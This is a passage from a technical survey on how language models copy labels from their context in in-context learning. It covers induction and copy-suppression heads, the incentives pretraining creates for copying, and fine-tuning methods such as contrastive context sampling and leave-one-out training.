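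The simple softmax example therefore probably overstates the effect of additional copies in longer prompts. If a head has a fixed amount of attention for matches, repeating every demonstration would give each match a smaller share without changing the balance between labels. This may help explain why GPT-3 did about as well when a prompt contained every example twice. Repeating only one demonstration could still increase its label's share and reduce the share left for other matches. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why the amount stays fixed, and they compared only two prompt lengths.

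### A signal that a label has repeated

The reader heads do not always retrieve a label. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Gao and Gao found that part of this improvement depends on whether any label has already appeared twice.

Gao and Gao compared pairs of prompts that had the same four demonstration sentences but different labels. The labels were foo, bar, bar, foo in one prompt and foo, bar, vex, baz in the other. They found a signal at the end of the query that was about +18 when labels repeated and −21 when they did not. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 help produce this signal by attending from each label to earlier copies of the same label. Switching these heads off reduced the signal from +18 to about zero, so the heads account for roughly half of the difference between the two prompts. Gao and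 Gao don't know where the other half comes from.

When no label has repeated, the readers put most of their attention on the sink and retrieve little. The repeat signal works mainly by lowering the sink's score. In three readers, adding this signal to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels' scores by 1.75 to 3.65.

A small change in score can have a large effect on attention. Suppose one of four labels matches and scores 3, the other three score 0, and the sink scores 6. The matching label receives about 5% of the attention. If the sink's score falls by 3.25, that share rises to 52%.

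Adding the signal also made the right label more likely in all three models. But the role of the heads that detect repeated labels is less certain outside Qwen. In SmolLM3, switching them off increased the margin by 0.90 nats, although the account predicts a decrease. Llama also relied less on repetition than Qwen, since it gave a label in 67% of prompts without a repeated label, compared with 10% for Qwen.

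### Heads that oppose copying

Some heads make a model less likely to copy. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one such head in GPT-2 Small. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", it works in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love", which is already in the text.
2. The head attends back to "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

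McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the head's output that these steps would produce. That part reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text, so suppression seems to be its main role.

Newer models also suppress words they have already used. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) asked models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, questions with several correct answers, such as the names of cities in a country. In the later layers, attention to the answers already given made the models less likely to repeat them. Dahiya and Blondin found that suppressing heads develop later in training than copying heads.

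Gao and Gao call the opposing heads in the label circuit "brakes". Qwen3-4B has 24 of them, which work against the most recent label. Switching them off in prompts with twelve demonstrations raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while switching off 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. Switching off the corresponding heads in Llama raised it by 1.90 nats.

Removing the brakes makes the correct label more likely on average, but the brakes make the answer depend less on the order of the demonstrations. The readers give more weight to recent labels, and without the brakes Qwen was biased towards whichever label came last. In the prompt with four reviews, d4 is last, so this bias would favour foo even though the query is a complaint.

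Suppression also makes it harder to measure copying by removing heads. When researchers remove a copying head, the heads that suppress its output have less to suppress, so the answer may change less than expected. In the task with two names, McDougall and colleagues found that this drop in suppression accounted for 39% of the model's recovery after they removed the main copying heads. A small change in the answer is therefore weak evidence that copying was unimportant.

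### What the circuit would do with an exact duplicate

No one has tested this circuit on duplicates, but some predictions follow from how it works. Suppose a prompt has 16 demonstrations, half of them praise and half complaints. One complaint is identical to the query but is wrongly labeled foo. The other seven complaints are labeled bar, and all the praise is labeled foo.

If these heads match only the class, the mislabelled duplicate scores the same as the other seven complaints. With a score of 3 for each complaint and 0 for each praise example, the label bar receives 83% of the attention that goes to labels, so the model should give the right answer. The duplicate would have to score about 1.9 higher than the other complaints for foo to receive more attention than bar.

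This doesn't fit the results of Lyu and colleagues, in which one mislabelled duplicate among 16 demonstrations made GPT-J and GPT-NeoX choose the wrong label most of the time. Those models must have matched something more specific than the class. Token-level induction heads are a plausible explanation, especially because that test put each label before its review, so copying the review's text could decide the answer. With labels after the reviews, the readers might also score an exact match higher, because the keys could contain more about the sentence than its class.

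When a set of demonstrations appears twice with its correct labels, however, the circuit can retrieve bar for the second copy of d3 from d2 as well as from the first copy of d3, because d2 and d3 are both complaints. The model could therefore predict bar correctly without looking up the duplicate, and blocking attention to the first copy of d3, as Gong and colleagues did, might make little difference to that prediction.

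Repetition could also strengthen the signal that opens the memory. No label repeats in a prompt with one demonstration per class, but showing the whole set twice repeats every label. This should strengthen the signal even though the second copy adds no evidence about the mapping, and the model would then be more likely to answer with one of the labels it had seen.

A repeat signal might explain why Qwen-VL-Chat became much better at naming objects in *VL-ICL Bench* once each example appeared twice, but this is uncertain because it is a different model and the task involved images. Researchers could test the explanation by repeating the made-up names with unrelated pictures. If that also made the model use the names, repeating the labels would be enough to produce the effect without repeating the pictures.

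## How pretraining rewards copying

The attention heads that copy labels form during pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. For each token, the training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and 3.0 nats when p is 0.05. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss, so it favours any skill that raises p on many tokens.

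Pretraining rewards copying wherever a passage repeats. Suppose a web page contains the labeled review "The battery died in a week. Label: bar" twice. In the second copy, the model can predict the next word by copying what followed the same words in the first.

| Token | First copy: probability | First copy: loss | Second copy: probability | Second copy: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| battery | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
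| died | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| in | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| week | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| bar | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The total loss for these tokens falls from 16.6 to 1.3 nats. "Battery" still has some loss in the second copy because many words can follow "The", and a single matching word is weak evidence that the whole passage is repeating. After a few more matches, the loss per token is close to zero.

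The label accounts for only about 0.7 of the 15.3 nats saved. Training would therefore favour copying even if no text contained labels, and a model that copies words can copy labels too.

Copying may also weaken the training signal for learning the mapping. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If copying "bar" raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, the size of the signal for learning that complaints take the label "bar" falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Labels that the model can't copy still give the full signal.

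### How much ordinary text repeats

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, 31.7% completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same context. This figure overstates the need for copying because it includes common pairs such as "of the", which a model can often complete without looking back.

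Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, also found longer repeated sequences, of up to 20 tokens, within 2,048-token stretches of Wikipedia and two collections of web text. In one example, a list of centaurs from Greek mythology, entry after entry has the words "attended Pirithous' wedding, fought against the Lapiths", followed by how that centaur died or escaped. The list resembles a prompt with demonstrations because the format stays the same while the details change. Copying from earlier entries predicts the format well but can't predict each centaur's fate.

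The pressure to copy is hard to remove without changing the loss. Şahin and colleagues first penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring token instead. They also reset induction heads in a smaller model as the heads formed, but that model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as a normally trained one.

Encouraging copying is easier. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) added suitably structured synthetic text to the training data of four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, and induction heads formed faster in all four. But more copying inside a model isn't necessarily useful. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) replaced a small part of the natural training text with snippets designed for copying, without changing the amount of computation. The paper cautions that such text may strengthen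 the internal signs of copying without improving what the model can do.

Models can take a long time to learn to copy reliably. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained 162-million-parameter models on 40 billion tokens. To test copying, they gave the model 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the beginning of one of them, which it had to complete. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and jumped at 15 billion.

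This may still be consistent with the idea that learning to copy lowers the loss, because the test is much harder than most copying in ordinary text. A broader measure of how much context helped the models had already settled after about 1.85 billion tokens. The models had probably learned to use easy repeats by then, and the later improvement affected too few tokens to change the average loss much.

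### Duplicate documents in the same context

Developers usually fill a training context with unrelated documents, so the earlier ones do little to help predict the next. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Pretraining*, grouped related documents instead. They represented 235 million web documents as vectors, linked each one to its ten nearest neighbours, and found a path that visited every document once and mostly moved between neighbours. They cut this path into contexts of 8,192 tokens.

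A document's nearest neighbour is often almost a copy of it, so Shi and colleagues removed near-duplicates first. To test whether this step mattered, they trained 1.5-billion-parameter models and measured their perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia.

| Documents in the same training context | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random | 8.2 |
| From the same broad cluster | 7.9 |
| Near neighbours, without near-duplicates | 7.3 |
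| Near neighbours, with near-duplicates | 8.3 |

Keeping the near-duplicates cancelled the whole benefit of grouping related documents. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so the rise from 7.3 to 8.3 is an increase of 0.13 nats per token. (The paper's text calls this change a decrease in perplexity, but its figures show an increase.)

Shi and colleagues suggest that the model may copy from the earlier document, which makes training unstable. The loss argument makes this plausible, because the model can predict many tokens in a near-duplicate by copying and can learn something else from only a few. However, they did not report measuring copying or instability directly in this comparison. Near-duplicates also reduce the variety of the training text, which could raise perplexity without any copying. A better test would keep the near-duplicates but place them in different contexts.

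By contrast, pretraining on related documents that were not duplicates raised average accuracy on seven classification tasks from 66.0% with random contexts to 71.3%, using 32 demonstrations per task. The models also became more likely to follow a passage that contradicted what they had learned in training, scoring 45.8 instead of 39.6 on one test. Without a passage, they did about the same or slightly worse on factual questions, and Shi and colleagues think the models had memorised less.

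An alternative method placed every document beside its nearest neighbours, even if this meant repeating popular documents in many contexts. A model trained this way had an accuracy of 61.8% on the classification tasks, worse than with random contexts. Shi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the repeated documents. The result suggests that repetition across contexts can also hurt performance, even though the model can't copy from one context to another.

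### Repetition and learning to look things up

Repetition can also help a model learn to use its context. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a lookup task. Each sequence contains pairs of symbols and ends with the first symbol of one pair, and the model must give the second. After "YI AX UR ZY CA Z", for example, the answer is Y. The pairs change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model can't store them in its parameters.

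Small transformers made almost no progress on this task for a long time, then learned it suddenly. Zucchet and colleagues explain the delay with a simplified model in which only one of the T tokens in a sequence is relevant. At first, the model spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token receives only 1/T of it. With so little attention on that token, the model learns to use it slowly, and until the model can use it, training does little to increase that attention.

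If the relevant token appears B times, it receives B/T of the attention from the start. In the simplified model, the delay is then proportional to

T√d / B

where d is the number of dimensions in each token's vector. Four copies of the relevant token should therefore cut the delay to about a quarter.

Repetition also sped up learning on the more complicated lookup task. Models learned it about four times as fast when the relevant pair often appeared more than once in a sequence, and about twice as fast when two symbols were the query more often than others across sequences. Zucchet and colleagues tested the models on sequences where the answer appeared only once, so the advantage did not come from easier test questions.

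Too much repetition made the models worse on this test, even though it always sped up learning on the training data. When the relevant pair appears several times and the others appear once, the model can get the right answer by choosing the most frequent second symbol, without using the query. This form of blind copying fails when each pair appears only once. With a lot of repetition, test accuracy started to improve only late in training, which Zucchet and colleagues attribute to the few training sequences that had no repeats.

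The same kind of repetition can therefore teach a model either to match inputs or to ignore them, depending on whether the training data also contain enough cases where the most frequent answer is wrong.

### Exact copies of the query during training

Bratulić and colleagues used repetition to train small transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on images. Each sequence had eight labelled images followed by a query image, and only the prediction for the query counted towards the loss. In 90% of the training sequences, at least one of the labelled images helped with the query. The other 10% had no such image, so the model had to rely on in-weights learning.

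The main comparison was between two kinds of helpful sequence:

- **Same class.** Three of the eight images were different examples of the query's class.
- **Exact copies.** Three of the eight images were the query image itself, with its label.

On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the models learned to use the context in both cases, but exact copies gave higher accuracy that lasted longer during training, and one exact copy was enough. On CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and a collection of textures, the models learned to use the context only when the training sequences contained exact copies.

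Bratulić and colleagues explain this with the two parts of an induction head. One part links each label to the image before it, and the other finds images that resemble the query. Neither part helps without the other, so training does little to develop either one first. When the context contains an exact copy of the query, the match is easy to find, and the model can start learning to link images with labels. Attention patterns in small models fit this explanation. A model trained with exact copies learned to link each image with its label, but one trained with different images of the same class did not.

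The test used classes that had never appeared in training. In the harder version, the prompt contained two labelled images from each of four new classes. The paper doesn't explicitly rule out the query image being one of them, but the prompts were designed as ordinary few-shot tests rather than tests with copies. If the query image was not among them, training on exact copies taught the models to match similar images, not just identical ones.

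Exact copies also helped with EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. Bratulić and colleagues tested models on three datasets not used in training. Guessing would give an accuracy of 33%.

| Training sequences | BNCI | HGD | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the same class | 33.49 | 33.24 | 33.82 |
| With some labels swapped | 35.15 | 34.75 | 38.82 |
| With swapped labels and exact copies | 37.56 | 39.65 | 47.66 |

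Swapping labels makes in-weights learning less reliable, so training rewards the model more for using the context. Adding exact copies improved accuracy on all three datasets, but two of the final scores were only 4 to 6 points above chance.

The benefit can also be temporary. In a smaller model trained on images, exact copies made it easier to acquire the ability to learn from context, but that ability faded as in-weights learning improved and the model could answer the training questions from its parameters alone.

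### Removing the reward for copying

Zucchet, Bratulić and their colleagues studied tasks that a model can solve by finding the right match. Şahin and colleagues asked whether copying is also necessary for tasks where the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text, one with the usual loss and one with the loss removed on the 31.7% of tokens that completed a repeated pair. The second model still processed those tokens but was not trained to predict them.

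The change greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 training steps, the normal model could continue a repeated sequence of random tokens with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the model without the copying loss. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens dropped at random, scored 93.5%, so less training signal does not explain the difference. Early in training, 12 of the normal model's 128 attention heads matched repeated tokens strongly, though this later weakened. In the model without the copying loss, only one head ever reached that level.

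Şahin and colleagues then gave both models five demonstrations of various tasks. They tested 34 tasks that call for new answers, such as giving the past tense of a verb. In a second version of the test, none of the demonstrations had the correct answer as a label. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Normal loss | Copying loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of three words | 94.9 | 19.1 |
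| Give the past tense of a verb | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Name a country's capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Capitalise a word | 78.2 | 59.0 |
| Classify sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Classify sentiment, correct label not shown | 2.7 | 36.8 |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| All 34 tasks, correct label not shown | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Accuracy collapsed on picking the first of three words, as expected, because that task requires copying. On the 34 tasks that call for new answers, the two models did about equally well in the ordinary test. When the correct label was not in the demonstrations, the model without the copying loss did better, which suggests that some of the normal model's success came from copying labels.

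The second version of the test is somewhat unfair to the normal model. In a sentiment task with only two labels, leaving out the correct one means all five demonstrations have the other label. Repeating that label is then a reasonable inference, as it was in the prompts where every label was "cat".

The training method may also make a model too reluctant to repeat a label. Suppose a training document contains a list of reviews, with "Label: bar" after each complaint. The colon and "bar" form a repeated pair from the second complaint onwards, so the model is not rewarded for predicting "bar", even if the review is new and the model used the rule that complaints are labelled "bar". The method therefore removes some of the reward for using a rule as well as the reward for copying. This may be why the model did badly on ordinary sentiment classification and much better when the correct label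 was absent.

Tasks in which each input has its own answer give better evidence. The demonstrations are unlikely to contain the correct past tense of a verb, so leaving it out made no difference to either model's score. The model without the copying loss was clearly better at past tenses and plurals. It was also better on average at translating single words, although it got only 6.1% right, compared with 4.3% for the normal model.

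A model can thus learn to perform tasks from demonstrations with much less copying than usual. But these tasks depend on knowledge from pretraining, so the demonstrations only have to identify the task. The results don't show that a model with little ability to copy could learn a mapping with arbitrary labels.

### Why copying can look like in-context learning

Copying and in-context learning are easy to confuse partly because researchers define in-context learning in different ways. Olsson and colleagues use the term for any way a model adapts to its context, whether or not the context contains demonstrations. One common measure compares the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th. If later tokens are easier to predict, the model must be using the earlier text.

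Şahin and colleagues found that this measure mostly reflects copying. It improved suddenly in the normal model when induction heads formed, but got worse in the model without the copying loss. When they used only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models did not differ significantly. The fact that the measure improves when induction heads form is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that these heads allow a model to learn tasks from demonstrations.

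The difference in loss also gives a rough estimate of how much copying helps with ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, the average loss on new text was 2.67 nats for the normal model and 3.76 for the model without the copying loss. If the two models did equally well on tokens that did not complete a repeated pair, the gap on the other 31.7% of tokens would be about 1.09 / 0.317 = 3.4 nats per token. Some of this gap is probably an effect of the method, because the model without the copying loss could give repeated tokens a very low probability without penalty.

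### When copying makes a model worse

Copying can also cause mistakes that later training has to correct. Dahiya and Blondin tracked this in the task with two names, where the right answer is Mary rather than the repeated name, John. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia with 160 million parameters preferred the right name in only 31.7% of prompts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two names.

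The model gave the repeated name an average probability of 0.0238 and the correct name 0.0118. In 98.67% of prompts, its most probable next token was neither name. The result therefore concerns which of the two names the model made more probable, rather than what it would usually have written.

The model improved overall during this period. Its loss on a sample of ordinary text fell from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000. Copying lowers the average loss if it is right more often than it is wrong, so a model can get better at predicting text while getting worse at this task.

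It recovered when a head developed that suppresses the repeated name. At step 2,000, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". That share rose to 85% by step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training. To test whether the head was responsible, Dahiya and Blondin copied its parameters from the fully trained model into the model at step 2,000. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. The copied parameters produced about 35% of the total improvement in the model's preference for the right name, so other parts of the model must also have changed.

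The early drop also occurred in nine other models of the same size, which had different random seeds, starting parameters or orders of training data. All nine fell below 50%, and their low points averaged 27.7%.

Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first. A suppressing head may have nothing to correct until the model starts to copy. Copying may also develop first because it lowers the loss wherever text repeats, while suppression lowers it only where copying would give the wrong token. Testing these explanations would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

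### Whether copying helps or competes

To recall an arbitrary pair, a model only needs to learn to look up and copy the answer. Copying also seems to be a useful first step toward classifying new images, because training on exact copies helped models learn to match images from the same class. Copying is much less important for tasks such as giving the past tense, where the model already has the necessary knowledge, and may even get in the way.

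Arbitrary labels combine these cases. To label a new complaint "bar", the model has to copy that word from the prompt. It also has to choose the right word to copy, either by matching the wording of an earlier review or by recognising that both reviews are complaints.

The competition is therefore mainly between choosing a label by matching the wording and choosing it by recognising complaints. Exact duplicates let the model find the label by matching the wording alone. Once it has learned to do that, they provide little training signal for recognising complaints. The image experiments suggest that a model can move from exact matches to more general ones, but only if its training data also includes cases where exact matching is not enough.

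A more selective version of the experiment by Şahin and colleagues could test this. It would remove the loss on a label only when the same input had already appeared with that label. The model would still learn to reuse labels for new inputs, but would gain nothing by looking up a duplicate's label. If it then became better at labelling new reviews with foo and bar, that would be good evidence that duplicates in pretraining hold back the learning of mappings.

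## Fine-tuning with examples in the context

In fine-tuning, developers can choose which examples come before each training target, whereas repeats in pretraining text are mostly accidental. This choice determines how often copying a label from the context gives the correct target.

Standard fine-tuning maximises the average of log P(y | x) over a set of labelled pairs. In-context fine-tuning places k other labelled pairs before the target and maximises the average of

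log P(y* | C, x*), with C drawn by Choose(D, x*)

Here x* is the target's input, y* is its label, D is the pool of labelled examples, C is the context, and Choose is the rule that picks k examples from D. The loss covers only y*, so the labels in C matter only if they help the model predict y*.

As with duplicates in pretraining, training favours copying if the context C always contains a close match to the target. If C never contains a close match, it helps the model little, and the model learns not to rely on it.

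Malu and colleagues wanted to avoid both outcomes. When users add corrected examples to the pool, the model should do better on similar inputs without further training. On inputs that resemble nothing in the pool, it should do at least as well as a model with standard fine-tuning. They compared three rules for choosing the context:

- **Random contexts** contain k examples drawn without regard to the target.
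- **Similar contexts** contain the k examples most similar to the target.
- **Contrastive contexts** vary in similarity, both from one training target to the next and within a single context.

### How contrastive sampling works

The contrastive rule has two settings, p and ε, which are both probabilities. For each training target:

1. With probability 1 − p, draw all k examples at random.
2. With probability p/2, take the k examples most similar to the target.
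3. With the remaining probability p/2, draw one example with a chance proportional to its similarity to the target, and the other k − 1 at random.
4. If the context came from step 1 or step 2, then with probability ε replace one of its examples with a paraphrase of the target's input, paired with the target's true label.
5. Shuffle the examples.

With p = 0.4 and ε = 0.2, for instance, 60% of contexts start out random, 20% contain the nearest neighbours and 20% mix one related example with random ones. A paraphrase of the target appears in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all contexts. In those contexts the model can copy the answer, but it has to find it among the other labels. The other 84% usually contain no such answer. Results were stable for p and ε between 0.1 and 0.5.

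For database queries, Malu and colleagues made the paraphrase slightly different from the target. In a question about whether a molecule causes cancer, they replaced the name TR183 with KAC16, and they made the same change in the answer. A model that copied this answer word for word would be wrong, so it had to reuse the query with the correct name.

### Accuracy at different levels of similarity

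Malu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The main task was translation from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian, with 50,000 training pairs for each language. They tested each model in each language on a general test set and a specialised one, such as legal or religious text, which makes 32 combinations of model, language and test set. Training contexts had zero to five examples, and test contexts had five.

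Malu and colleagues tested four kinds of context: five random examples, the five examples most similar to the test input, four random examples plus the most similar one, and four random examples plus a paraphrase of the test input with its correct translation. They grouped the results by the similarity between the test input and its closest match in the context, on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted scores below 0.33 as low similarity and scores above 0.67 as high.

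| Training | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Below standard fine-tuning | Above standard fine-tuning |
| Standard, without examples | Good | Worse than no fine-tuning |
| Random contexts | Good | Worse than standard fine-tuning |
| Similar contexts | Worst of the fine-tuned models | Better than with random contexts |
| Contrastive contexts | Close to the best | Best or among the best |

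This pattern held in most of the 32 combinations. The most surprising result is that a model fine-tuned with random examples in its context used a closely matching example less well than a model fine-tuned without any. This is because standard fine-tuning only lets the ability to use examples weaken, but random contexts train the model to ignore them.

The high-similarity results are hard to interpret because copying gives the right answer when the context contains a paraphrase with its correct translation. Contrastive training also included such paraphrases, and the other methods did not. When Malu and colleagues left them out by setting ε to zero, accuracy at high similarity fell. The advantage of contrastive training at high similarity therefore comes mostly from using near-copies, which is valuable if users supply them but is weak evidence that the model learned the mapping.

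In text-to-SQL, which turns a question into a database query, contrastive contexts gave the best accuracy at all levels of similarity across eleven databases. Similar contexts did no harm at low similarity, because the pool was so small that even the nearest examples were often not very similar. In semantic parsing, which turns a request into a structured command, the results in Spanish, German and French resembled those for translation, and similar contexts also did badly at medium similarity. In a small artificial task with letter sequences, by contrast, similar contexts gave the best accuracy at low and medium similarity.

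### Why close matches weaken in-weights learning

Malu and colleagues explain the results with a simplified transformer that predicts a number:

ŷ = a₀f(x*) + a₁y₁ + … + a_k y_k + a_m ȳ

Here f(x*) is the model's own estimate from its parameters, y₁ to y_k are the labels in the context, and ȳ is their average. The weights a₀ to a_m add up to one. If the loss is the squared error, its derivative with respect to the model's own estimate is

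2a₀(ŷ − y*)

The training signal for in-weights learning is thus proportional to a₀. When the context always contains close matches, the model can lower its loss by shifting weight to their labels, which reduces a₀. At a₀ = 0.05, an error of a given size produces one twentieth of the signal it would at a₀ = 1. When contexts are random, a₀ moves towards 1 instead, and the model stops using the labels.

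The formula also shows how blind copying could arise. If all k inputs are about equally close to the target, the model can do well by weighting each label by the similarity of its input, or by averaging the labels. Training on such data does not favor the first method over the second. Training does favor the first method when one example closely matches the target and the others are unrelated, because the average is then a bad guess.

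The experiments support the first half of this explanation better than the second. In one, Malu and colleagues added paraphrases of all the training inputs to the pool and then chose the most similar examples, so every target's context contained a paraphrase of it. Accuracy was good at high similarity and dropped sharply at low similarity, as the formula predicts. Without paraphrases, however, mixing random contexts with similar ones worked as well as using contrastive contexts, so step 3 of the sampling procedure made no measurable difference. Malu and colleagues suggest that real neighbours already differ enough in similarity to provide some contrast.

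Another part of the set-up may have made similar contexts look worse. For that method, Malu and colleagues kept only training targets whose context examples had an average similarity above 0.5. The model was therefore trained less on inputs without close neighbours, and it later did badly on those inputs.

Separate evidence suggests that helpful contexts reduce in-weights learning. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question followed eight documents, of which none, four or all came from the question's field. Training with a larger share of relevant documents raised accuracy when the test documents supported the right answer, but lowered it when there were no test documents or when they supported a wrong answer. Context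 length is an unlikely cause because the number of training documents was constant.

Uzunoglu and colleagues call this "context addiction". They also found that relevant documents shifted the training updates from feed-forward layers, which researchers often associate with stored knowledge, to attention. In the translation experiments, Malu and colleagues trained only attention matrices, which may have made it harder to store the task in the parameters. When they also trained the feed-forward layers, accuracy rose overall, but the methods still compared in much the same way.

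### Three scores for what a model has learned

Malu and colleagues tracked three scores during training to see whether a model translated a sentence from its own knowledge or took the translation from the context. In the formulas, ŷ_C is the model's output with context C, ŷ_∅ is its output with no context, K measures the similarity of two inputs, and sim measures the similarity of two outputs. Each score is an average over many test inputs and contexts.

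**In-weights score** = sim(ŷ_C, ŷ_∅), with random examples in C

This score is high if random examples hardly change the output. It doesn't compare the output with the correct translation, so a model that gave the same bad translation every time would also score well.

**In-context score** = Σⱼ K(x*, xⱼ) sim(ŷ_C, yⱼ) / Σⱼ K(x*, xⱼ)

For this score, C contains a paraphrase of the input with the correct translation, along with k − 1 random examples. If k is 3, the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the input, and the other two examples have 0.1 each, the paraphrase's label has a weight of 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82. A model that reproduces this label scores about 0.82 if the label has nothing in common with the other two labels.

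**Copy score** = the largest sim(ŷ_C, yᵢ) over all i except i*

Here i* is the position of the paraphrase, and C is the same kind of context with its labels shuffled. This score uses BLEU as sim to detect literal copying, since BLEU counts shared words and phrases.

Take "The battery died in a week" as the input, with German as the target language. After shuffling, a context with three examples might be:

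| Input in the context | Label after shuffling |
|---|---|
| The soup arrived cold. | Der Akku war nach einer Woche kaputt. (the battery) |
| After a week, the battery was dead. | Das Zimmer hatte eine schöne Aussicht. (the room) |
| The room had a lovely view. | Die Suppe kam kalt an. (the soup) |

The paraphrase is in the second row, so the score ignores the label there and compares the output with the other two:

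| Output | Likely reason | Copy score |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence about the room | The model followed the matching input | Near 0 |
| The sentence about the soup | The model copied without matching | 1 |
| The sentence about the battery | The model copied without matching, or translated correctly | 1 |
| A correct translation in different words | The model used its own knowledge | Low to moderate |

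The third row shows a weakness of the score. The correct translation is still in the context, beside the wrong input, so a model that ignores the context and translates well can look like one that copies blindly. Leaving the correct label out of the comparison would fix this.

### How the scores change during training

| Training | In-weights score | In-context score | Copy score |
|---|---|---|---|
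| Random contexts | Rises steadily | Falls steadily | Falls |
| Similar contexts | Clearly lower than the others | Stays level or rises | Higher than the others |
| Contrastive contexts | Rises, slightly behind random | Stays level or rises | Falls |

The weakness of the copy score probably doesn't explain the difference in the last column. This weakness should raise the score most for models that translate well without help, but similar contexts produced the weakest in-weights learning.

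However, the effect on copying is small. Malu and colleagues write that the tendency to copy blindly "mildly rises" with similar contexts. They expect this tendency to vary because many targets have few close neighbours, so a context of nearest examples is often partly random. They also point out that shuffled contexts never occur in training or in use. They treat the copy score as a stress test of whether a model relies on the similarity of inputs, and do not claim that it predicts how often a deployed model would copy blindly. The poor accuracy at low similarity is only indirectly connected with copying, since weaker in-weights learning or distraction by irrelevant examples could cause it.

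### When following the closest match is the aim

A model's in-context score rises when it reproduces the label of the most similar input. Lyu and colleagues called this behaviour copying and tried to prevent it. The score does not depend on whether the label is correct, so if the paraphrase came with a wrong translation, a model that reproduced it would still score well.

The two usages suit different purposes. Lyu and colleagues worked with random labels, so counting reliance on a close match as a fault made sense. Malu and colleagues had in mind a translation model whose users correct its mistakes. If a user has corrected a sentence and nearly the same sentence comes up again, the model should reuse the correction. Reusing it for an unrelated sentence would be wrong under either approach, so a separate score for blind copying is useful.

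A model could get perfect in-context and copy scores by finding the nearest input and repeating its label, so neither score tests whether it has learned a mapping from the context. Such a model would still mislabel the example about the battery that lasted for weeks.

### Leaving an example out of its own context

A simple precaution in in-context fine-tuning is to keep each example out of the context used to train on it. With the four reviews, this gives four training tasks: predict the label of d1 from d2, d3 and d4, predict the label of d2 from d1, d3 and d4, and so on. For k examples, this leave-one-out training minimises

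−Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | C₋ᵢ, xᵢ)

where C₋ᵢ contains every example except the i-th. The model can't copy yᵢ from an exact duplicate, and the training tasks resemble the real one, in which the query is normally absent from the demonstrations. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) excludes the input from its own demonstrations for the same reason.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) used this construction to update a model for each new task, training only on that task's demonstrations. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 50.5% with ordinary prompting to 57.8%. Training on the same pairs without demonstrations in the context gave 51.5%. On 80 visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), training without demonstrations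 in the context solved 11 fewer puzzles than the full method.

These comparisons show that demonstrations in the training context help, but not whether leaving the target out of its own context helps, because Akyürek and colleagues did not report a version that kept it in.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison with a related method in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*. They left the model's parameters unchanged and trained the internal vectors that the model computes from the demonstrations. When training on one demonstration, they hid the vectors at its position with an attention mask. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a different model in each column. NLP-LR is a set of 26 language tasks.

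| | NLP-LR | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no training | 35.6 | 41.2 | 50.4 | 13.3 |
| Training with the target's vectors visible | 42.6 | 41.5 | 54.4 | 23.8 |
| Training with the target's vectors hidden | 44.2 | 43.7 | 57.9 | 22.5 |

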